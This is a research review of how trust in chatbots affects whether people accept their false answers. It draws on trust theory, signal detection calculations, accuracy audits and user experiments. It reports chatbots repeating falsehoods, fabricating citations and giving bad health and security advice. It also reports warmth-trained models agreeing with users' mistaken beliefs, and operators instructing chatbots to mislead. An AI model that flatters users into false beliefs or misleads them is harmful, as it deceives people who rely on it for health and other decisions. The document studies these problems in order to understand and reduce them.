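# Trust in Chatbots and Whether People Accept or Resist Their Misinformation

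## What does it mean to trust a chatbot?

A chatbot, or conversational agent, is software that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and use those patterns to compose answers. People now bring chatbots questions they used to take to a search engine, a newspaper or a nurse, and some of the answers are wrong. The error may come from the model or from an unreliable web page the chatbot retrieved, and sometimes an operator has instructed the chatbot to mislead. All of this counts as misinformation, meaning false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

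Whether a chatbot's wrong answer does harm depends a good deal on the reader. She may believe it, act on it, pass it on, check it or ignore it, and her trust in the chatbot presumably affects which she does. It is hard to find out how much, because "trust" refers to several different things, and a study that measures one of them may reveal little about the others. Researchers studying trust between colleagues, in autopilots and in online shops ran into the same problem decades ago.

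### Beliefs, intention and reliance

A person may ask a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. If she judges the chatbot competent, honest and well-meaning, those judgements are her trusting beliefs. Her willingness to go by its answer is trust intention. Reliance is what she does with the answer, in this case whether she takes the ibuprofen, and we can learn that only by watching her.

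The usual account of trusting beliefs comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) asked why one person at work trusts another. Earlier writers had proposed as many as ten relevant characteristics, which Mayer and colleagues reduced to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within some domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with the figures but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is goodwill towards the trusting person, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. In their model, these beliefs are grounds for trust, which they define as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party.

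McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar (2002), in *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce*, turned ideas like these into questionnaires and tried them out on a hypothetical website offering legal advice. They treated trusting beliefs and trusting intentions as separate constructs. McKnight and Choudhury (2006), in *Distrust and Trust in B2C E-Commerce*, used the same site with 405 students. A typical belief item was "If I required help, LegalAdvice.com would do its best to help me", and a negatively worded intention item was "I would feel nervous relying on LegalAdvice.com in a tough legal situation". Either could be used in a survey today with a chatbot's name in place of the website's. The negative wording matters because McKnight and Choudhury found that distrust was a distinct attitude and not simply a low score for trust, and that the positively worded intention items better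 predicted willingness to follow the site's advice.

Mayer and colleagues insisted that researchers measure reliance by recording actual behaviour. They suggested counting acts of monitoring, because the more a person checks up on someone, the less she is relying on him. In chatbot studies, researchers commonly have a participant answer a question, show her the chatbot's answer, and let her answer again. They then count how often she switches to the chatbot's answer. Opening a cited source or running a separate search before deciding would count as monitoring.

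The 1995 definition covers only a party that seems to act with a will of its own. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but under this definition he does not *trust* the weather. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as such a party. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on people working with automated systems, avoided the problem by widening the definition to "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Their agent may be a person or a machine. This works well enough for ability, but benevolence is still an awkward quality to attribute to a program. A user who rates a chatbot as well-meaning may be thinking of the company behind it, or only of how politely it responds.

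### Why stated trust and reliance diverge

Lee and See also explained why people's answers on a questionnaire may not match their behaviour. They used a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on, or the effort of switching it on may outweigh the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also matter. A person who is sure of her own knowledge may overrule a system she rates highly.

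Asking a chatbot a question takes almost no effort, while checking the answer means finding and reading a second source. So a person who reports doubts about chatbots on a questionnaire may still accept what one tells her because checking is tedious.

In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person acts on her trust only if it is greater than the risk she perceives. A user may therefore follow a chatbot's recipe for lentil soup but ignore its advice on a dose of medicine, even though her opinion of the chatbot is the same. People also cooperate with parties they do not trust when nothing important is at stake or when they have no alternative. Their decisions depend on the risk they perceive, which may be the wrong one. Among the students whom McKnight and Choudhury surveyed, those who saw more risk in giving information to web vendors were somewhat less willing to share it (r = −0.19), but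 this worry had no detectable relation to their willingness to follow the site's legal advice (r = −0.03).

Part of the gap arises because questionnaires tend to ask about the chatbot in general, whereas reliance concerns one answer on one subject. Mayer and colleagues thought the question "Do you trust them?" incomplete without "to do what?", since ability in one domain may not carry over to another. A survey in which most respondents express distrust is therefore weak evidence that they would reject a false answer, and an experiment in which participants adopt the chatbot's answers does not establish that they think well of it.

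### Accepting and rejecting, rightly and wrongly

Reliance is neither good nor bad in itself. Lee and See begin with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Engineers call the first failure misuse and the second disuse. The possibilities for a chatbot's answers form a grid.

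| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Calibrated trust is high where the chatbot is right and low where it is wrong, which keeps both errors rare.

Trusting a chatbot appropriately takes more than knowing how often it is right. Suppose a user knows that a chatbot is right nine times in ten and therefore believes everything it tells her. Her estimate of its accuracy is correct, but she falls for every wrong answer. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and a system's capability, "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity" for how far it attaches to particular functions.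 The user in the example has calibration without resolution or specificity.

Good judgment of a chatbot's answers means separating true answers from false ones, which is different from how readily a person accepts answers of any kind. Counting only the falsehoods people accept misses this difference, because someone who rejects every answer would get a perfect score.

### Discernment and the acceptance threshold

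Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception and memory, separates a user's acceptance threshold from her discernment. It assumes that she finds each answer more or less convincing, and that true answers are more convincing on average, though some false answers are more convincing than some true ones. Her acceptance threshold is how convincing an answer must be for her to accept it. Her discernment is the difference between how convincing she finds true answers and false answers on average.

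If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, two observable numbers are enough to calculate everything. Let H be the share of true answers she accepts and F the share of false answers she accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), is discernment; at zero, she accepts true and false answers equally often. The second, c, locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting.

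Suppose a user accepts 80% of a chatbot's true answers and 40% of its false ones. The corresponding z-scores are 0.842 and −0.253, which give a d′ of about 1.10 and a c of about −0.29. The d′ shows that she has some ability to tell true answers from false ones, and the negative c shows that she is mildly inclined to believe them.

Now let her trust the chatbot more, and suppose that the extra trust lowers her threshold by 0.5, to about −0.79, while her discernment stays where it was. Running the formulas backwards, with Φ as the inverse of z, gives her new acceptance rates:

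H = Φ(d′/2 − c) ≈ 91%

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c) ≈ 60%

With more trust, this user accepts more of the chatbot's answers, both true and false. That improves her decisions if the chatbot is right more than about 64% of the time and worsens them if it is right less often. If 90% of its answers are true, her share of correct decisions (true answers accepted plus false ones rejected) rises from 78% to about 86%, but if only half are true, it falls from 70% to about 66%.

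The calculation treats believing a false answer and dismissing a true one as equally bad, which they seldom are. Out of 1,000 answers from the 90%-accurate chatbot, the trusting version of this user accepts 99 more true ones and about 20 more false ones. The extra trust is well worth it for film trivia. It stops being worth it once believing a falsehood is more than about five times as harmful as dismissing a truth, which could easily be the case for questions about medicines.

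The other assumption, that discernment stays constant, may be too optimistic. Mayer and colleagues cite an older suggestion that low trust leads to closer monitoring. If so, a user who comes to trust a chatbot will probably check its answers less, and checking is one of the ways she tells true answers from false ones. Suppose her d′ drops from 1.10 to 0.80 as her threshold falls. She then accepts about 88% of true answers and 65% of false ones, and she decides correctly 83% of the time with the good chatbot and 62% with the bad one. Experiments are needed to find out whether greater trust only lowers people's thresholds or also reduces their discernment. Either way, making people warier is a limited remedy, because a higher threshold reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, and only better discernment can reduce both.

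### How often chatbots are wrong, and how many people ask them

No single figure exists for how often chatbots are right, and the published ones depend heavily on who chose the questions. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested 11 leading chatbots in January on ten false claims then circulating. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) had put the rate for ten chatbots at 18% in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, so the rate has both risen and fallen. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a later test, with 30 questions that the American broadcaster and NewsGuard based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries at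 the top of search results called for more caution. These tests all used planted falsehoods. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a European Broadcasting Union study, journalists instead graded more than 3,000 responses about the news and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them.

The results of health audits vary even more. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026). The models date from February 2025, and the researchers designed the questions to push them towards misinformation, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains, so the result may not mean that current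 chatbots are normally as unreliable as the coin-flip chatbot in the example above. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer models on an easier subject, a wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers (18%) contained something inaccurate or misleading, with four from Copilot, four from Gemini 3.5 Flash and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. None of the 44 answers met the criterion for potentially harmful advice.

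Sources are a separate weakness, because a link can make a poor answer look well supported. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports on 540 queries about stem cells as a treatment for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links that six chatbots supplied, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments. The share was 53% for Meta's Llama and under 1% for Grok. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, but *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no invented links or studies. A user who learned how far to trust a chatbot's citations about rosacea would therefore misjudge its citations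 about HPV vaccines, and vice versa.

Many people could make that mistake. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts chatbot use at 49%, compared with 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question changed in between. About a quarter of adults use chatbots daily. Around four in ten use them to search for information and 13% get news from them, while a quarter or fewer seek medical advice from them. Six in ten read the AI summaries in search results. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, but Gottfried and colleagues found them more likely than older adults to expect that it will affect them badly.

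## Do people who trust chatbots more accept more false answers?

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants who trusted chatbots more accepted more of the false answers. They also accepted more of the true ones, and over all six questions they scored about the same as participants who trusted chatbots less.

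In the online experiment, each question had four options, and the chatbot's answer was on the screen from the start, with links to its sources. The chatbot got three questions wrong, chosen at random for each person. For example, when asked which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil, some participants saw the correct answer, Colombia, and others saw Venezuela. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or go to any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened. Most earlier experiments had given people either a chatbot or a search engine, but people have both at home.

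After the last question, participants rated four statements about chatbots in general, including "I can trust AI chatbots" and "AI chatbots are dependable", from 1 to 7. The average was 3.43 (standard deviation 1.15), slightly on the distrustful side.

### How much difference trust made

Yazan and colleagues report their results in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each figure below is the change in log-odds associated with one additional standard deviation of trust.

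| Outcome | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was right | +0.54 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.37 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | +0.71 |
| Answering correctly, all questions together | +0.06 (no detectable effect) |
| Sending the chatbot a message | +0.99 |
| Opening another AI source | −1.18 |
| Opening a non-AI website | −2.72 |

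Trust had no detectable effect on overall accuracy because the chatbot was right half the time, and trusting participants lost about as much accuracy when it was wrong as they gained when it was right. When it was wrong, trust increased agreement more than it reduced accuracy. This makes sense because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer, Venezuela, still had to pick the correct one, Colombia, from the remaining three.

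Probabilities are easier to picture. When the chatbot is wrong, the model puts the log-odds of agreement at −0.60 for a participant with average trust. One standard deviation either side gives:

Low trust: −0.60 − 0.71 = −1.31, or about 21%

Average trust: −0.60, or about 35%

High trust: −0.60 + 0.71 = 0.11, or about 53%

"High trust" is not especially high here. It corresponds to about 4.6 on the seven-point scale, only a little above the midpoint.

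The percentages are for the model's reference participant, who used a neutrally worded chatbot, saw a wrong answer on her first question and was average on everything else in the model. They depend on the assumption that each step up in trust adds the same amount to the log-odds, however much the person already trusts chatbots. The model also holds constant how hard she thought each question was for the chatbot. If people who trust chatbots also tend to think questions are easy for chatbots, some of the influence of trust is counted under that difficulty rating, and the full difference could be larger.

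Participants' ratings of how difficult a question would be for the chatbot predicted agreement more strongly than trust did. One standard deviation more perceived difficulty lowered the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by 1.87. But participants were not very good at judging difficulty for the chatbot, because higher ratings also lowered the log-odds of agreeing with a right answer, by 1.55. People also differed a great deal for reasons the model did not explain. One standard deviation of that unexplained variation was 1.42, as much as the full difference between low and high trust.

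People who trusted the chatbot more seem mostly to have been readier to accept any answer, true or false, with little sign that they were worse at telling the two apart. The same calculation for right answers gives acceptance rates of about 64%, 75% and 84% from low to high trust. In log-odds, the gap between accepting right and wrong answers narrows from 1.88 at low trust to 1.54 at high trust, a change well within the margin of error.

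### Who checked, and whether it helped

Trusting participants were no worse at telling true answers from false ones, which is a little surprising because they checked answers much less. When they did check, they tended to ask the same chatbot that had given them the answer.

The coefficient of −2.72 for non-AI websites is not directly comparable with 0.71. Participants were so consistent in checking or not checking that the raw coefficient makes the drop in checking look larger than it is. By a standard approximation, the share of questions for which people opened a non-AI website would still fall substantially, from about 72% at low trust to 53% at average trust and 34% at high trust.

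Of the 199 participants, 82 opened non-AI websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some but not all. Yet when Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to believe the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. According to the logs, participants were no more likely to visit a non-AI website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

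By contrast, a survey without logs found almost no relationship between trust and self-reported checking. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people, most of them young students and frequent chatbot users, whether they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked before acting on them. Two thirds said they double-checked, and the correlation with trust was 0.01. With only one question on each, the survey could have missed a weak relationship. After Pyae removed five people who had given identical answers throughout, the correlation was −0.12, still compatible with zero. People may also report the checking they think they ought to do, so their answers, including those of the 115 "conditional" checkers, are not a safe guide to their habits.

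The number of non-AI websites a participant opened also had no detectable relation to accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. This may be largely because of the questions. Yazan and colleagues found that current chatbots could answer most of the items in an existing question set, so they wrote five of their six questions themselves, on subjects where sources conflict. For example, a participant who doubted the chatbot's answer about Venezuela could find a Wikipedia list that also ranked Venezuela above Colombia. Checking would presumably help more on a question with a clear answer in the first search result.

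Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI tool to verify the first, but their data only weakly support this. Participants who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate than those who didn't. However, a given participant was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. The higher accuracy may therefore come from differences between the people who consult several AI tools and those who don't, rather than from consulting the extra tools.

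Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, studied how 15 technically minded participants in their twenties checked ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease. Participants judged the answers first from their own knowledge and then with ten Google results beside each answer. With the results in view, they accepted 77% of the 28 right answers, up from 70%. They also seemed to accept the wrong answers more often, but there were only two, and the paper's counts of who rejected them are inconsistent. Participants who clicked more links rejected more wrong answers (r = 0.63), so reading the linked pages may matter more than having search results on the screen.

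### Chatbot literacy and a warm tone

Yazan and colleagues also measured what they call chatbot literacy, by asking participants how familiar they were with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model". When the chatbot was wrong, one standard deviation more literacy raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.41. But more literate participants did not check more, and they were not detectably less likely to agree with the wrong answer. They may have been better at finding the right option after rejecting the chatbot's. Frequent chatbot users tended to have more literacy, which went with more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong, but also more trust, which went with fewer.

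The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. Some participants had a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to "dive in" further, while the facts and links stayed the same. The warm version raised the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by 0.72, about as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in trust. For the reference participant, this raises the probability of agreeing from 35% to 53%. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of them held it against the chatbot.

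Warmth had a significant effect only on wrong answers, which Yazan and colleagues emphasise, but its estimated effect on right answers was nearly the same (0.66) and just missed significance (p = 0.057). A simpler reading is that warmth made people more willing to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Even that is tentative, because the effect across all answers was also not significant, and warmth changed neither accuracy nor checking.

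### Did the trust come first?

These results would follow if trust led people to accept answers without checking them, but also if checking answers affected how much people trusted the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues refer to "baseline" trust, but participants rated their trust after the six questions. By then, participants who had checked answers had probably found an error and might well have given the chatbot a lower trust rating because of it. Those who had accepted every answer without checking had less reason to do so. Trust ratings would then correlate with both agreement and checking even if trust had caused neither.

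Measuring trust before the task avoids this problem, and researchers who have done so find a weaker link. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, had 149 people classify patterns of simple shapes with an AI system's recommendations, and asked about trust before one of two blocks of the task. The correlations between trust and following the recommendations were notably low. Participants' behaviour instead matched what the researchers had told them about the system's reliability. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and also found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low on average. These findings make it more likely that the timing of the questionnaire inflated the link that Yazan and colleagues found, although classifying shapes is not much like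 asking a chatbot a question.

Another approach is to change something that should affect trust and see whether reliance changes too. In an early experiment of this kind, with money at stake, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024, *Trust and reliance on AI*) found that just knowing advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much, even when it contradicted other information they had and their own assessment. This shows that the source of advice can cause overreliance, but not that the people with the most trust were the ones who over-relied.

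*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by manipulating a chatbot's track record. In the third experiment, students answered 30 reasoning questions, then went back over five of them with advice from an AI. On the first four, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. Only half the students learned the correct answer after each round.

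| Record over the first four questions | Accepted the final false answer, with feedback | Accepted it, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

These figures are for students who held a conversation with the AI. With feedback, a good record made them about three times as likely to give up a correct answer for a false one. Students were randomly assigned to see a good record or not, so the record must have caused the difference. It is less certain that the record worked by building trust in any deeper sense than an expectation of correct answers. Among other students, who saw only a one-line hint, 25% accepted the false hint when the record was good, compared with 6% otherwise. They may simply have learned that the hints were usually right.

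Without feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Jones and colleagues had found the same in an earlier experiment on questions the students were unsure of. On the last question, the students went along with the AI about nine times in ten, whatever its record. Yet they rated the AI with the perfect record as less often incorrect than the others. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students' suspicion may have been too faint to affect their decisions, or that their decisions may have influenced their later ratings. The same reverse influence could also be at work in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

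Reliance also tended to be high from the first conversation and to fall when feedback exposed errors. New users may therefore accept false answers without first building up trust. Without feedback, they may not discover that an answer was false, because people often ask chatbots about things they cannot easily judge themselves.

### Following advice one doubts

Low trust does not reliably protect people either. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people who were not security professionals to set up a Windows computer for working from home with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks, apart from some unplanned errors. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters, turning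 off the screen lock or running several antivirus programs at once.

Participants completed 16 of the 30 bad-advice tasks by following the bad advice. Four people gave the chatbot very low trust ratings on a task but still followed its advice, while five others with low ratings did not. One participant said they would not trust a chatbot to help the average person secure a computer, but opened two firewall ports on its instructions.

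Trust ratings could also depend on whether the chatbot's directions worked rather than on whether its advice was good. Some participants trusted it more when it gave accurate directions to a Windows setting, even though its advice about what to do with the setting was bad. One person's rating rose from two to three on the screen-lock task, apparently because the directions worked. Directions that failed lowered trust, whether or not the advice was sound.

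The conditions made compliance easy. Participants had no internet access, the task instructions told them to act on the chatbot's advice, and the computer was not their own, so a mistake would have no consequences for them. With only 15 participants, the proportions are also very rough. The participants' explanations are more informative. They suggest that when people doubted the advice, their knowledge of the subject often determined whether they refused to follow it. One participant rejected the recommendation to run more than one antivirus program because it contradicted what they had learned. The same person had never configured a firewall and followed the chatbot's instructions for doing so, despite having "little confidence in their correctness".

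## Does a friendly, conversational style make false claims more believable?

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) had 477 American adults use a health assistant that gave them false information. Participants given a chattier version trusted it more. Experiments with other kinds of friendliness have found weaker effects or none.

### Routes from style to belief

Much of this research starts from the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people use stereotypes about machines to judge the information machines give them. The positive machine heuristic is the belief that machines are precise and free of personal bias, which may lead people to find a machine's claims more credible. People who hold the negative machine heuristic see machines as mechanical, incapable of subjective judgement and unable to detect emotions. They might accept a chatbot's arithmetic but doubt its opinion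 about a persistent pain.

The two forms lead to opposite predictions. If chattiness makes a chatbot seem less like a machine, its answers could become less believable because it seems less objective, or more believable because it seems less rigid and unfeeling. The theory doesn't predict which effect is larger.

A friendly, conversational style may also make false claims more believable by creating social presence, the feeling of being in someone's company. People in conversation usually assume that the other person is telling the truth, and asking for proof can seem rude. They may treat a chatbot the same way if it greets them and remembers what they said.

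People tend to judge statements as more likely to be true when they are easy to process, a quality called fluency. Language models write smoothly whether or not they have the facts right. Confident wording may have a similar influence. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites experiments in which the assertiveness of a model's wording affected how often people thought it was wrong.

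An answer may also be convincing because it seems written for the person reading it. S. Shyam Sundar describes chatbot answers as "hyper-specific to your particular question" in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University article about the experiment. A chatbot can tailor its answer to a woman whose back pain began after a day of gardening, while a web page on back pain is written for everyone who has it. The tailored answer may be better than the web page, but it will feel just as personal if its medical claims are wrong.

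### An assistant that recommended ginger

Liao and Sundar told participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it a sample prompt. One of the assistant's false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

The assistant, called Aida, used scripted dialogue, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. Unlike the plainer version, the chatty version greeted participants, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing. In both, the false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

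Participants found the information more credible when it came from the chatty Aida. Liao and Sundar preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting the data, and assigned the versions at random, so the style very probably caused the difference. Published summaries give the direction of the effect but not its size. With roughly 240 people per version, such a comparison has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so the effect need not be large.

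Liao and Sundar attribute the extra trust to a weaker negative machine heuristic. The chatty Aida seemed less cold and mechanical, but participants did not think it was more accurate or objective. If that is right, people can believe a chatbot more without thinking it knows the facts any better.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Liao and Sundar randomly assigned the chatbot's style but could not assign people's beliefs about machines. They asked about those beliefs after the chat, along with trust, so a participant who trusted Aida for some other reason might also have described it as less mechanical. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar emphasised social presence instead. The two accounts are compatible, since a chatbot that feels like company probably doesn't feel very mechanical, but it is hard to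 tell which matters more.

It is equally hard to tell which feature of the chatty version mattered. A company could drop the small talk and the typing effect without users losing much. Remembering earlier messages is much more useful, and if memory accounts for most of the extra trust, a simple change of tone would not remove the problem.

The experiment also tested only a chatbot that misinformed people. The chatty style might have made correct health information more believable by the same amount. If so, the style made people more willing to believe claims in general, but no worse at telling true ones from false ones. That is also the simplest reading of Yazan and colleagues' warm-tone result.

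### Checking by choice and by compulsion

In the same experiment, Liao and Sundar tested whether a way to check the information would offset the misplaced trust. They used a framework by Sundar that separates the effect of seeing a feature from the effect of using it. One group had no verification feature, one saw only a cue, one had to click a verification button before continuing, and one could click the button or skip it. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a button that did not work.

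The cue by itself made almost no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check. In the optional group, 61 of 122 people clicked.

The optional group is poor evidence of the button's effect, because its members chose whether to use it. Suppose half of them are sceptics who would rate the ginger claim's credibility 3 out of 7 under any conditions, and the other half are trusting people who would rate it 5. If only the sceptics click the button, and it changes nobody's mind, those who clicked would still give an average rating two points lower than those who didn't. The group as a whole would average 4, the same as a group with no button, which shows that the button had no effect.

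The compulsory condition avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click, including people who would have skipped an optional button, and participants were assigned to it at random. A difference between this group and the group without a button is therefore an effect of checking. This comparison doesn't show how to get people to check. If checking lowers everyone's belief by the same amount and half of users do it, an optional button lowers average belief by half as much as a compulsory one.

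A compulsory button would also interrupt people who had received correct answers. The experiment can't show how they would react, because all the checks concerned false information. Good evidence might reassure them, or being made to check might leave them warier of the chatbot in general, so that they rejected more true answers along with the false ones.

### A friendly chatbot and a scientific one

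Even half is a high rate of checking sources. Degachi and colleagues gave 57 people in the EU and UK a conversation about coffee and heart health with two source links beside every answer, and 38 never opened one.

The researchers wrote two personas for the chatbot. The friendly one used emojis and humour, and warned that unfiltered coffee could "mess up your cholesterol levels". The scientific one cited statistics and called filtered coffee "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog the arteries. Both gave the same facts in three answers, one of which contained an error. The linked pages had the correct information, so checking them would have exposed the error. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct response.

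Degachi and colleagues expected the scientific persona to seem more authoritative and so discourage people from checking sources. People with the friendly persona loaded the source pages more often, but they did not open reliably more distinct links. The persona had no detectable effect on agreement with the chatbot, accuracy or trust. The friendly version was not rated as more benevolent either, averaging 10.10 against 10.64 for the scientific one, a difference well within chance.

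The result for page loads is fragile. Participants loaded source pages about 200 times, and four people with more than 20 loads each account for at least two fifths of that total. The statistical model suits counts whose variance is close to their mean, but the overall variance here was about 16 times the mean. Unless the other variables in the model explain most of that spread, the model overstated the certainty of the difference between personas.

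The lack of an effect on agreement isn't strong evidence that tone doesn't matter, either. With fewer than 30 people per persona, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, which would be very large for a change of wording. Each participant also saw only one false answer.

Responses to the chatbot's style differed with health literacy, a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. Participants with high health literacy clicked more links when the chatbot was friendly, as predicted, while those with low health literacy clicked more when it was scientific. The low-literacy group also tended to see more risk in the scientific version, contrary to the prediction that its authority would reassure them.

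Degachi and colleagues suggest that less health-literate readers may have struggled with the scientific wording and opened the links to work out what it meant. If so, plain and friendly language gives the people it is supposed to help less reason to look further, because they understand the answer at once. They propose that a chatbot could vary its persona with its confidence to encourage checking where it is needed. However, only 17 participants had low health literacy, and they were divided between two personas, so the sample is small to base such a design on.

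Some participants saw the links themselves as a reason to trust the chatbot. One was satisfied with it because it had supplied sources, but admitted, "I did not double check it".

### Conversation, static text and voice

Chatbots also differ from older sources in presenting information as a conversation. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl et al., 2024) compared the same information presented as a text chatbot's replies, a voice assistant's speech and a static encyclopedia entry. Participants rated the credibility of either an accurate version or a partly inaccurate one. They were better at detecting inaccuracies in the static text than in either kind of conversation, whether the sources were labelled ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia or had no brand.

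Unlike the ginger experiment, this comparison included accurate information, so it bears on discernment. Conversation seems to have made people worse at telling good information from bad, not merely readier to accept both. Part of the reason could be that a reader can skim an encyclopedia entry and return to a sentence that sounded odd, while a listener has to catch the error as it goes by. But discernment was also worse in text chat, where the words stay on the screen.

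### Warm models also make more mistakes

In all these experiments, the researchers changed only the presentation, not the facts. To make a chatbot warmer, companies usually have to train the model or give it new instructions, which can also change the facts it gives. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) studied models' answers, without human participants.

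Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and language models and rewrote the models' replies to be warmer while keeping the content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, including OpenAI's then widely used GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers. The warmer models gave more wrong answers than the originals on every test.

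| Test | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical reasoning | 8.6 |
| Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.2 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across models and tests. This is a substantial increase, because the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test.

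When Ibrahim and colleagues added a message expressing sadness to the question, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher for plain questions in the same analysis. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a mistaken user, such as one who asks for the capital of France and adds that she thinks it is London. When questions included false beliefs like this, the gap was 11 points. A warm chatbot may therefore give friendly confirmation of a health myth that a user already half believes.

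Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any extra training makes a model less accurate by training two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The error rates of these cold models stayed about the same or fell. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a general loss of ability does not explain their errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, produced smaller and less consistent increases in errors. The usual tests would not have revealed the problem, but the models date from 2024, and developers who know about it may be able to train models to be warm without making them less accurate.

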